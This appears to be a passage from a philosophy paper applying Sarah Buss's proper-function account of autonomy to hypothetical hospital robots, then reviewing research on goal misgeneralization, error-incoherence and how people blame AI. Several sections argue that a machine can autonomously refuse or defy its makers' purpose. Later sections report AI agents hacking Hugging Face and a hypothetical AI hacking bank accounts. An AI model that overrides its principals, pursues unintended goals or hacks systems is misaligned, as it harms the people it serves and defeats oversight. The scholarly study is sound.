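The speed of the change also matters. If a manufacturer retrained a robot very gradually, letting each small change settle before making the next, the robot might never be without a working identity. It could end up with entirely different values and have acted autonomously throughout. A cult could do the same to a human recruit. This result is uncomfortable for Buss because it means manipulators can avoid interfering with someone's autonomy by working slowly.

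It can also be unclear whether a manufacturer is still giving a robot its first training. Bales mentions that training might amount to brainwashing if it changed desires a system already had, but he sets this possibility aside. On Buss's view, the answer would depend on whether the robot's earlier dispositions had settled, not on when the manufacturer declared it finished.

But it is hard to say what settling would mean for a robot. Beth needs time because her habits and friendships have to adjust to her new values. If the delivery robot has stopped learning, its new priorities are as firmly in place a minute after the intruder leaves as they will be next year. If stability means resisting change, the robot has a new identity before the nurse places her order, and it stays at the dock autonomously. If stability instead requires time, Buss has to explain why waiting matters when nothing in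 the robot changes.

Repairing a robot after tampering seems to serve its will by removing an obstacle, unless the intruder's priorities are already the robot's own. In that case, a technician who restores the old priorities destroys a working identity, just as the intruder did. The hospital would still have good reasons to restore them, since it needs its drugs delivered, but it wouldn't be respecting the robot's present will.

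Authority could still matter indirectly, by changing what the robot is supposed to do. If the robot's function depends on what the people responsible for it intend, an authorised technician who makes drug deliveries its lowest priority may also change its function. If an intruder made the same change, the function would stay the same and the robot would be malfunctioning. Anyone who judged a robot's autonomy by its makers' intentions would then have to treat the two cases differently, even though the robots had identical priorities. Buss avoids this result for human beings because she judges their condition by what they themselves need.

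## Applying Buss's condition to artefacts

A delivery robot has no human needs, so Buss's condition doesn't apply to it as it stands. In *Autonomous Action* she states the condition for human beings, and Taylor notes that she says nothing even about human adults who come into existence in an instant. To apply her idea to robots, we have to generalise it, and the result is not something she has defended:

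> An agent of kind K fails to act autonomously if and only if elements or symptoms of K-malfunction decisively influence its intention.

If K is the human species, this is the human flourishing condition. For anything else, we need to know which kind matters and what members of that kind are supposed to do. A nurse is also a daughter and a taxpayer, but Buss can single out her species because she remains human whatever else she becomes. There is no equally obvious choice for the robot. It is a product made for a purpose and a system shaped by training. A more advanced model might also maintain itself or reason about what to do. Each description suggests a different standard of malfunction.

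The condition also assumes that the agent has an intention, so suppose that a later model of the robot forms intentions in all four cases. In Design failure, suppose that the alarm rule enters the robot's deliberation and outranks everything else. In Fault, suppose that the robot would still have left the dock if there had been a fire there, so that its staying was an action.

### Four standards and four cases

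Did the robot stay at the dock autonomously? The generalised condition gives these answers:

| Case | Makers' purpose | What training selected | Self-maintenance | What a reasoning agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | No | No | No | No |
| Tampering | No | No | Yes | Not until its new priorities settle |
| Design failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it can't reconsider the rule |
| Learned refusal | No | Depends on the ten allergy runs | Yes | Yes |

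*Makers' purpose.* The makers built the robot to bring drugs to the wards when staff order them. In Fault, the memory module that determined which option ranked highest doesn't do what the makers intended. In Tampering, every component works, but the stored priorities, which are meant to send the robot out with drugs, now keep it in. An intruder can't change what the makers intended, so this is a malfunction too. In Learned refusal, the disposition to withhold the drug determined the robot's choice, and that disposition keeps the robot from doing its job.

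In Design failure, by contrast, the robot is exactly as its makers built it. If a malfunction has to be a departure from the design, the robot didn't malfunction, and it stayed at the dock autonomously. (On Baker's broader usage, bad design is a malfunction, and the robot doesn't act autonomously in any of the four cases.) Learned refusal is different because nobody designed the robot's disposition, even though every robot with the same training would have it. A programmer wrote down what robots should do during an alarm, but for allergies the only standard for the robot's behaviour is the job of delivering what staff order.

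Suppose that training shaped both the robot's priorities and the way it scores its options. In Fault, damage stops the scoring from doing what training selected it to do. In Tampering, the intruder altered the priorities, and a trained part that somebody has altered can fail by the standard of training, much as a badly set bone can fail by the standard of evolution. But if she had instead spent the night rewarding the robot for staying at the dock, training would have selected the new priorities too, and the robot would have been doing what it had most recently learned to do.

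In Design failure, the trained scoring rates the delivery highly, as it should, and the rule then forbids the delivery. Training didn't produce the rule, so by this standard the rule has no function and can't malfunction. For Learned refusal, the answer is yes if the makers' scoring program rewarded withholding the drug in the ten allergy runs, and no if it rewarded delivering the drug. There is no answer if it rewarded neither.

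It is strange to judge whether the robot governed itself this morning by how somebody scored ten exercises. Buss has her own reason to reject this standard. In a passage that Taylor quotes, she holds that people act autonomously when their character decisively influences their intentions, "no matter how they acquired these psychological traits".

*Self-maintenance.* Suppose the later model replaces its own worn parts and uses its memory to keep track of them. The bad module is then a malfunction by this standard, so the robot in Fault did not act autonomously. The dock is a safe place to spend the morning, but the condition concerns what produced the intention, not whether the result was good for the robot. The other cases involve no malfunction, because the intruder's priorities, the alarm rule and the disposition about allergies all leave the robot as good as ever at keeping itself in existence.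 This standard therefore seems to give the wrong answer about Tampering.

*What a reasoning agent needs.* Anything that reasons about what to do needs dispositions stable enough to guide its decisions, inference that works, and the ability to change course when its reasons change. In Fault, the inference fails, because the robot's priorities favour the delivery and its scores favour the dock. In Tampering, the intruder destroyed the dispositions by which the robot decided, so it doesn't govern itself until new ones settle. (If settling only means being hard to change, that could happen at once.)

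In Design failure, whether the robot governs itself depends on how it would respond to correction. If it would set off once the nurse told it that the noise is only a call bell, the bad rule is like a false belief, and people with false beliefs still govern themselves. But if it would follow the rule's wording whatever she told it, the rule determines its decision regardless of the reasons. In Learned refusal, the robot has everything it needs for reasoning, since it weighs a recorded allergy against an order and would presumably deliver the drug if the nurse corrected the record.

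### Refusals that can't be autonomous

Judging by the makers' purpose gives some answers that are hard to accept. The robot that blindly follows a badly worded rule counts as governing itself, while the one that declines to give penicillin to an allergic patient does not.

The example generalizes. Any disposition that leads an artefact to defy its purpose is, by this standard, a malfunction, and if that disposition settles what the artefact does, the artefact isn't acting autonomously. So, by definition, no artefact can autonomously defy its purpose, however good its reasons. Suppose a company had built Mogensen's Artemis to keep its accounts. She discovers that the company is defrauding pensioners, thinks about this for a month, and refuses to continue. She meets all the conditions that Mogensen offered as jointly sufficient for autonomy, but by the makers' standard her refusal merely shows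 that she is malfunctioning.

The makers could, however, intend some refusals. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch three ways to build a machine that refuses orders. It can have a fixed list of commands to reject, such as any that involve private information. It can run a series of checks on certain commands, such as those that interrupt another task. Or it can start by checking commands at random and learn from the results which kinds to check. A delivery robot of this last type might learn to question orders for allergic patients. Its refusals would be what the makers hoped for, even though nobody at the manufacturer had thought about allergies.

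But such a machine disobeys its users for the sake of its purpose, which is different from rejecting the purpose. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that machines are primarily tools that extend people's will. Mirsky assumes that an artificial agent with any autonomy keeps to a "persistent mission", a goal or set of goals that it is meant to achieve. These are reasonable assumptions for engineers to make about the machines they want to build, but they don't show that an agent that abandoned its mission would have failed to govern itself.

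Allowing for intended refusals also makes autonomy depend on what the manufacturer hoped for, which seems irrelevant. Two robots could learn the same disposition from the same practice runs and give the same reason for withholding the same drug. If one manufacturer hoped its robots would learn to refuse some orders and the other hoped they never would, only the first robot would refuse autonomously. We don't reason this way about children. If a couple has a son because they want someone to take over the farm, he isn't malfunctioning if he becomes a dentist instead.

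### Machines made to obey

Suppose the hospital also owns an errand robot, which its makers built to do whatever is at the top of its list, no matter who put it there. An intruder writes "stay at the dock" at the top, and the robot stays. It is working as its makers intended, so if their purpose sets the standard, its staying is autonomous, even though the intruder determined everything it did. A robot whose function is to obey is functioning well when someone else controls it, so by that standard it would lose its autonomy only if a fault led it to ignore the list.

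Bales opens with a human example from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The state shows flowers to babies of the Delta caste and gives them electric shocks so that they will grow up to hate nature, because people who simply enjoy nature create no work for the factories. A Delta woman is working properly, by the standard of her conditioners' purpose, if she turns away from a meadow, and is defective if she stops to pick flowers. Buss doesn't have to accept this, because the Deltas are human and she can judge them by human needs. She can't do the same for the errand robot, which belongs to no species whose needs could take priority over its makers' purpose.

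The problem arises for only some machines that serve people. Bales points out that people bred Labradors to enjoy retrieving, but that a Labrador has many other desires and often wants to keep fetching after its owner has had enough. The delivery robot is a little like the Labrador. Its purpose serves the hospital, but it can still work out for itself which corridor to take, whereas the errand robot's purpose leaves it nothing to decide.

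One could try to exclude the errand robot by adding self-respect to what a reasoning agent needs. Bales finds it plausible that autonomy requires self-respect, and he argues that a servant whose every desire depends on someone else's fails to recognise its own independent value. The errand robot would then be malfunctioning as an agent precisely when it did what its makers wanted. But it isn't obvious that a robot with no opinion about its own worth is reasoning badly. Perhaps a lack of self-respect looks like a malfunction in people because people normally develop some and tend to live worse without it, neither of which need be true of a robot.

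### When there is no standard

An ordinary delivery robot does almost nothing to maintain itself. If only self-maintenance can give a thing functions, nothing in this robot has a function, so nothing in it can malfunction. Because Buss's condition is an "if and only if", every intention the robot forms then leads to an autonomous action, in both Fault and Learned refusal. The makers' standard has the same consequence for a robot that lightning assembles from scrap, since it has no makers. On this reading of the condition, a thing could be perfectly self-governing just because no standard of proper function applies to it.

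The obvious fix is to require good functioning instead of the absence of malfunction. An agent of kind K would then act autonomously only if it functioned at least minimally well as a K. Taylor sometimes explains Buss's idea this way. The change makes little difference for human beings, because they all fall under the human standard. But if something falls under no standard, all its actions are autonomous under the original condition and none are under the revised one.

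Taylor considers a similar choice about how a psychic identity develops. One could require proper development or only rule out improper development, and he suggests that instant adults may be a reason to prefer the weaker requirement. The weaker requirement does little harm in his case because an instant adult still has to function minimally well as a human being, but the robot made by lightning doesn't have to meet any further requirement.

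The revised condition is too strict, however. Suppose that lightning had assembled a robot with all of Artemis's abilities. It would be odd to say that the robot could never govern itself merely because nobody had made it for anything. A defender of the revised condition can answer that the robot is at least a reasoning agent and can therefore function well or badly as one. That answer seems right, but it applies to anything that can deliberate about what to do, so it avoids the problem only by adopting the reasoning-agent standard for every such agent.

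### What function adds to reasoning well

The reasoning-agent standard gives the most plausible answers about the four robots. But it lists what reasoning requires, so it is unclear why a robot that lacks one of these things should count as malfunctioning rather than just reasoning poorly.

Suppose that two robots are equally bad at noticing reasons to leave the dock. One has a damaged memory module. The other has a simple planning program that its makers designed to consider no more than two options. By the reasoning-agent standard, the robots fall equally short, even though only one is broken. A theory that required only responsiveness to reasons would also treat them the same. We could distinguish them by how their makers designed them, but that would bring back the makers' standard and its implausible results about refusal.

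A further problem is that something belongs to the kind "reasoning agent" because it reasons, so a robot whose reasoning fails badly enough seems to drop out of the kind and is then no longer supposed to reason well. Davies raised the same difficulty about hearts that can't pump. Part of the answer was that a deformed heart still descends from working ones, but reasoning agents needn't have any ancestors in common. We can say that the robot in Fault is a reasoner that has broken down, because it reasoned well until the module went bad, but we can't say this about a machine that has always reasoned badly.

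Buss and Westlund complain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains unclear why a capacity to respond to external reality should be relevant to governing oneself. The notion of function may still explain the connection. If reasoning is what makes the robot the kind of agent it is, then whatever stops it from reasoning interferes with the agent itself, just as Buss thinks depression interferes with a human being.

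Taylor discusses a similar proposal, that endorsing one's actions matters because it expresses one's identity as a rational being rather than as a human being. He replies that this would be another passive account, which would need its own defence and would not show that Buss is wrong. That seems correct, and it means that the version of Buss's account that works best for robots is a rival to her own.

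The two versions give different verdicts about people. If the depressed teacher who turned down the post still responds to reasons, she may well have all that a reasoning agent needs. If we applied the reasoning-agent standard to everyone, we would have to say she refused autonomously, and Buss would lose one of the cases that best support her account.

Buss could instead keep the human standard for human beings and use the other for robots. A robot that reasoned just as the teacher did might then be autonomous, although she was not. Standards can differ in this way. A resting pulse of thirty-five is normal for a horse but worrying in a teacher, because the two need different pulse rates to stay alive. It is harder to see why the same reasoning should belong to a robot and not to a person, unless autonomy in people depends on needs that robots don't have.

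### Restricting the condition to beings with a good of their own

Perhaps Buss's condition should apply only to beings with needs. On Taylor's reading, a human malfunction is something that prevents a person from meeting her basic needs, so this restriction would not be an arbitrary addition to Buss's account. It would also rule out the makers' standard, since what a manufacturer wants from a robot is not something the robot needs.

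How much the restriction excludes depends on which things have a good of their own. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, accept that even traditional artefacts do, because they think this best solves the puzzle about engineered organisms. If they are right, the restriction excludes hardly any artefacts. It also would not avoid the problem about refusal, because on their view an artefact's good depends on the ends for which people selected its parts.

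Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, argues for a narrower class of things that have a good of their own. He thinks oil changes are good for an engine only in the sense that they keep it fit for the job people gave it. On his view, a thing has a good of its own if it sustains and renews itself in a way that adapts to its surroundings. Bean plants do this when they grow thicker stems in windy places. So does a Venus flytrap, which avoids wasting energy on false alarms by closing only if something touches two of its triggers within twenty seconds. Responding in these ways makes certain things matter to plants, even though they can't care about anything.

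Bruckner offers this as the best explanation of why humans and deer have a good of their own. Those cases give it little support, because humans and deer also have feelings, which might explain it just as well. His better argument is that healthy gut bacteria matter to a person who has never heard of them. His opponents can answer that the bacteria matter because of how she will feel without them, though they can't give this answer for plants.

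He accepts that self-maintaining machines of the near future would have a good of their own. The restricted condition would then cover the later model that replaces its own parts, but not the ordinary delivery robot. That avoids the absurd result about things with no standard. But for the later model, the condition would give the same answers as the self-maintenance standard, which implied that a robot with an intruder's priorities stays at the dock autonomously.

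If Mogensen is right that only beings with feelings can be benefited or harmed, the restriction excludes every robot without feelings, including Artemis if she has none. But Artemis governs herself. The restricted condition is consistent with this because it doesn't apply to her, but something else must then explain her autonomy, presumably her capacity for rational reflection, her competence and her history. If these are enough for her, Buss has to explain why they aren't enough for a human being.

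Buss might find an answer in the way Mogensen introduces autonomy, as a capacity that addiction and mania can subvert, "at least in beings like us". This leaves room for the view that human self-government can fail in ways that Artemis's cannot. Even so, a depressed person with all of Artemis's abilities would be a difficult case for Buss, because it would be unclear which part of self-government that person was failing at.

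### Judging a machine as a product and as an agent

A conscientious objector may be healthy as a man even if he is useless as a soldier. The army's standard is relevant to whether he should stay in the army, but it can't show that his refusal isn't his own. We could likewise judge a machine both as a product and as an agent. The robot in Learned refusal would then be an unsatisfactory product, because the hospital bought it to deliver whatever staff ordered, but nothing would be wrong with it as an agent. The errand robot would be an excellent product but, if autonomy requires dispositions of one's own, a poor agent. The robot in Fault would fail by both standards.

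On this reply, an artefact can defy its purpose autonomously, and obedience no longer counts as self-government. The reply also fits people's different reasons for asking whether something has gone wrong. A hospital seeking a refund needs the product standard, while someone who wonders whether retraining the robot would erase part of its will needs the agent standard.

Contraception suggests that something can be in working order while it defeats the end for which it exists. Natural selection favoured human traits because they helped people leave descendants, but a woman who takes the pill so that she can finish her degree is not malfunctioning. Selection gave functions to her parts and capacities, including her ability to foresee consequences and plan for them, and these are working properly when she makes her decision. The pill stops her from ovulating, but that results from her decision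 and did not influence it. Her case therefore differs from that of a woman who stays childless because the mechanism behind the desire for children has failed.

Something similar could happen in a robot. Suppose its makers gave it a general ability to plan and the aim of keeping patients alive. It reads the record, works out that the amoxicillin could kill this patient, and stays at the dock. Each part does what the makers meant it to do, but together they prevent the delivery. So even by the makers' standard, a refusal need not involve a malfunction, provided we apply that standard to the robot's parts and not to the robot as a whole.

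The comparison has a limit. Nobody made human beings to reproduce, so the woman isn't failing to fulfil anyone's purpose for her. But somebody made the robot to deliver drugs, so the robot as a whole is failing to do its job even if all its parts work. A defender of the two standards can accept this and call it a failure of the product.

The source of the agent standard is less clear. The objector was a human being before he enlisted and will be one after his discharge, so the army's standard doesn't determine whether he is well. A robot has no life apart from its job. We can judge it as a reasoning agent, but then it is again uncertain what the notion of malfunction adds. If an ordinary delivery robot doesn't reason well enough to be an agent, we can judge it only as a product, and the question of whether it governed itself doesn't arise.

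### What rival accounts imply about the same robots

Coherence and reasons-responsiveness accounts don't need a standard of malfunction. If we treat the robot's stored priorities and standing rules as its point of view, they give roughly these answers to whether it stayed at the dock autonomously:

| Case | Coherence | Responsiveness to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | No | No |
| Tampering | Yes | No, unless the intruder was careful |
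| Design failure | Yes | No |
| Learned refusal | Yes, if the disposition fits its other priorities | Yes, if it would respond to a corrected record |

The robot in Fault isn't autonomous, and a coherentist can explain this by saying that it stayed at the dock even though its priorities favoured the delivery. That explanation is doubtful, because a man who eats a third doughnut while thinking he shouldn't also acts against his own judgement. Buss and Westlund argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that weak-willed people like him still govern themselves, though less thoroughly than people with stronger wills. Buss's condition lets us distinguish the two cases, because occasional weakness of will is presumably normal in human beings and a corrupted memory is not normal in the robot.

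The coherentist gets the wrong answer in Tampering, because staying at the dock fits the intruder's priorities. The same problem arises in Design failure, where staying at the dock fits the alarm rule. In Learned refusal, the answer depends on the robot's other priorities. Withholding penicillin fits well with a concern for patients' safety, but withholding drugs from people with long surnames probably wouldn't fit with anything.

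Theories that require responsiveness to reasons give nearly the same results as the reasoning-agent standard. The robot in Fault would have stayed at the dock whatever was on the patient's record. It would have left if there had been a fire, but most of these theories require an agent to respond to more than one kind of reason. In Design failure, the robot can't tell a bell from a fire. In Learned refusal, the robot responds to the patient's allergy, and would presumably respond to the news that the patient had outgrown it.

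The two accounts can differ about Tampering. An intruder who puts drug deliveries at the bottom of the robot's priorities makes it unresponsive to patients' needs. But Buss and Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider manipulating a brain so that every endorsement it produces is highly responsive to reasons. Suppose the intruder is a doctor who gives her own ward a moderate advantage in the robot's priorities, which the robot will ignore if another ward has an emergency. She also rewrites the other priorities to her own taste, without making the robot any less sensitive to patients' needs. The robot now responds to a wide range of reasons, so it is autonomous on any theory that requires only this. On the reasoning-agent standard, it lacks autonomy until its new dispositions settle.

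Someone who favours responsiveness to reasons could exclude the doctor's robot by adding a historical condition like Mele's. The two accounts would then give the same verdict on the robot this morning, but they might give different verdicts later, as Mele's and Buss's theories do on Beth.

Buss's account has its clearest advantage over these rivals in cases of depression and fatigue, where people may respond to reasons and still seem not to govern themselves. The nearest equivalent in a robot might be a power-saving mode that limits it to comparing two options when its battery is low. If this makes the robot overlook a good reason to leave the dock, it has become less responsive to reasons, and both accounts can explain why it wasn't autonomous. If the robot overlooks nothing, neither account gives us reason to doubt that the decision was its own. A junior doctor at the end of a twenty-hour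 shift differs from the robot because she needs sleep whether or not she has overlooked anything.

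## Behavioural evidence for telling error from goal pursuit

A nurse who finds the delivery robot at its dock can't see its memory module or stored priorities, but she can push it down the corridor, change its orders and watch what it does. If it finds a sensible way back to the dock from wherever she leaves it, she has some reason to think it isn't moving at random. Researchers have developed more precise measures based on this kind of reasoning. These can rule out some explanations of a failure, but it is less clear that any of them could show that a machine governed itself.

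### Planners and devices

Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground. But we can predict a Go program better by assuming that it wants to win. That assumption is short and predicts a good deal, whereas the program's network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Dennett calls explaining a thing by physical laws the physical stance, and explaining it by what it wants the intentional stance.

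Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between the stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that connects inputs to outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it plans how to reach the goal but sometimes makes mistakes. An observer then compares how probable the two descriptions make the behaviour on record:

P(agent | record) / P(device | record) = [P(record | agent) / P(record | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

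The last fraction represents what she believed before she saw the record. Orseau and colleagues treat agents and devices as equally likely beforehand, so their fraction equals one.

Suppose a porter leaves a delivery robot at the far end of a building, and it passes six junctions on its way back to the dock, each with three exits. One hypothesis is that it is heading for the dock and takes the shortest way at each junction with a probability of 0.9. The other is that it turns left with a probability of 0.9, wherever that leads. On both hypotheses, it takes each of the other two exits with a probability of 0.05. The robot takes the shortest way all six times, which means turning left at three of the junctions. The first hypothesis gives this record a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and the second gives it 0.9³ × 0.05³, or about 0.00009. The record therefore favours the first hypothesis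 by 5,832 to 1. If the shortest way had been left at every junction, both hypotheses would have given the record the same probability, and it would not have helped to decide between them.

The robot might also be following some rule other than "turn left", so a fair comparison has to include many devices. Orseau and colleagues average over a class of devices and a class of agents. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons, while a device responds only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead. Each figure below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description assigns to the record, so a lower figure means a better description.

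| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

In the first row the difference is 6.85, so the agent description makes the record about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable as the device description does. The triangle that wastes thirty steps still counts as an agent, because few simple devices would have reached that balloon at all. Random movement has a 0.92 probability of coming from a device, although neither description fits it well.

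The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In another record, the triangle sets off towards one balloon, then turns round and goes to a different one. The device description scores 64.5. The agent description scores 92.1 if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but 30.3 if it may occasionally change goals. The behaviour therefore looks purposeful only to an observer who considers agents that can change goals.

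The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. A planner is a computer program, so if she counts every program as a device, one of the devices will plan a route to a balloon. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then carries only a fixed extra penalty, however long she watches. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which helps to distinguish the two descriptions. They acknowledge that their definition of agency is relative to an observer. Butlin, by contrast, thinks agency depends on how something learned, which nobody can tell from its path through a grid.

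The test separates pursuing a goal from merely reacting, but not from malfunctioning. On the original morning the robot stayed where it was. Modelling it as a device that never moves would predict this as well as modelling it as a planner whose goal is to be at the dock. If the porter moves the robot and it comes back, the planner model predicts better. But, as with Frankfurt's test of guidance, the robot in Fault could come back too.

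### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The network was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The network usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging enemies as skilfully as before.

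Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the character dies or gets stuck. A player that fell into the first pit and one that ran past the coin would both score zero, but only the second would seem to be achieving its goal.

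It is harder to say what goal the system was pursuing, because during training, going right, going to the wall and going to the coin all led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues separated the first two by making the end wall permeable. The character passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the part of the network that chooses moves was apparently aiming to go right. Another part, which estimates how many points will follow, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different goals, which makes it doubtful that the system as a whole had one.

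The trained network did not ignore the coin entirely. A character that couldn't see the coin would still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such a character would miss it. The trained network missed it slightly less often.

In another experiment, it is unclear whether anything went wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which was a failure if its job was to find lines but a success if its job was to find yellow things. As with the ten allergy runs that gave no points either way, nothing in the training settles which it was supposed to do.

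Langosco and colleagues make their distinction exact by borrowing the test from *Agents and Devices*. They say a system's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new setting and the agent description still predicts its behaviour better than the device description. In a grid test, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location came from an agent, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered mostly at random. However, they built these paths as clear examples of each kind, so the result shows only that the definition can sort clear examples. They admit that it is hard to choose a sensible range of possible goals for a realistic system, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

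Later work concentrated on preventing the failure. Langosco and colleagues had already found that putting the coin in a random place in just two per cent of the training levels greatly reduced it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the network pursue coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that is meant to work even if every training coin is at the far right. The system keeps learning in the new levels without any information about reward there, and reportedly pursues the coin. These are small networks playing simple games. The original result, now several years old, establishes that a system can keep its skills while pursuing a goal other than the intended one, but not how often this happens in other systems.

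The hospital could run a similar experiment on the robot in Learned refusal. Staff could take the allergy off a test patient's record and order the same drug again. If the robot then delivers it efficiently, its earlier failure wasn't due to an inability to find the ward. But if somebody had broken into the CoinRun network after training and made it always go right, it would have run past the coins and through the wall in the same way. The experiment can therefore distinguish a lack of skill from the pursuit of an unintended goal, but it doesn't show where that goal came from.

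### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

When an AI system fails, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or it may just be a mess. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure how much of a system's failure is of each kind. They give it the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error. It is zero if a system always goes wrong in the same way, and one if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

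Suppose nurses give each of three robots the same order ten times. A robot can end up at the ward, the dock, the pharmacy or the lift, and only the ward is right. The Brier score, one of the paper's scoring methods, represents each outcome as four numbers, with a 1 for the place where the robot ended up and a 0 for the others. A robot's error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), averaged over its ten orders.

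| Robot | Ward | Dock | Pharmacy | Lift | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

For example, Robot B's average outcome is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.48. Robot C makes the fewest mistakes but has the highest error-incoherence. The measure depends on what a system's mistakes are like, not how many it makes.

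Hägele and colleagues applied measures of this kind to language models released in the first half of 2025, usually with at least thirty attempts at each task. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about how a model would respond to, for example, being disconnected. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Difficulty might explain this, since hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

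Model size had mixed effects. In one family, larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions, while on the hardest questions their mistakes were if anything less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. The networks seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers to a question also reduced variance without affecting bias, but a robot can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as driving into the wrong ward.

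Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of more advanced systems on complex tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that they define "incoherence" in a technical sense and then write as if it had its ordinary meaning. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, but maintained that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

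Critics have also objected to the experiments themselves. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more answers to some questions than a short one can. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the questions, whichever model was answering them. This seems a good objection to drawing conclusions about models by comparing longer and shorter attempts, though it doesn't cast doubt on the correlation. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

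The most important exchange in those comments for telling malfunction from agency concerns a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. The author agreed that such a model is perfectly coherent by this measure. Robot A could be such a machine. If a bad memory module sends it to the dock every time, its error-incoherence is zero, just as it would be if it had a fixed goal of staying there. RobertM draws a related distinction between bias that comes from being unable to do a task and bias that comes from being disposed not to do it. The measure can't distinguish these because it depends only on the answers themselves.

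Inconsistent mistakes needn't be malfunctions either. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a machine that at first checks commands at random. It would treat identical orders differently while working as its makers intended. Conversely, even a badly damaged deterministic machine would respond the same way each time it received exactly the same input.

Bias can also be measured only against a right answer. The ten refusals in Learned refusal are ten errors, all of them bias, if the robot should deliver the amoxicillin, but they aren't errors at all if it should withhold the drug from a patient with an allergy. So we can't use the measure to decide which standard to apply, and whether the robot was autonomous under Buss's condition depended on that standard.

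### What tampering leaves unchanged

Suppose the nurse tries all three methods on the robot in Tampering. It returns to the dock from wherever the porter leaves it, so treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour better than treating it as a simple device. It finds its way as skilfully as it did last week, so it hasn't lost its abilities. It also refuses the same order ten times out of ten, so its error-incoherence is zero. She could get the same results in Learned refusal. They count strongly against a random breakdown, but none of the methods measures autonomy, because none shows whose priorities the robot is acting on or whether it had any of its own before the intruder arrived.

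A language model's written reasoning may offer further evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and used records of the agents' reasoning to infer their motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR treats how an agent reasoned and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour as separate questions.

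That separation matters for the robot too. In Tampering, a sincere record of its reasoning would show it comparing its options and choosing the dock because deliveries have low priority, but not that somebody had rewritten the priorities overnight. The hospital would learn more from the robot's access logs, or from restoring last week's priorities and repeating the order. In Fault, the hospital could swap the memory module and see whether the robot then delivers the drug. These checks test what caused the robot's intention, which we need to know to apply a proper-function account.

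### How people assign responsibility

People decide who was responsible without waiting for checks like these. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI system that gets money by hacking into bank accounts. In the first of five studies, the user had asked the AI only to make money, and the AI chose the hacking itself. Fifty participants rated how far each party had caused the losses, from 0 to 100. The mean rating was 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for the user, a gap of 0.78 standard deviations of the paired differences. Participants also assigned more blame to the AI than to the user.

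The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people, but the group sizes they give add up to 162.

| What the AI decided | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack banks | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The means only | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

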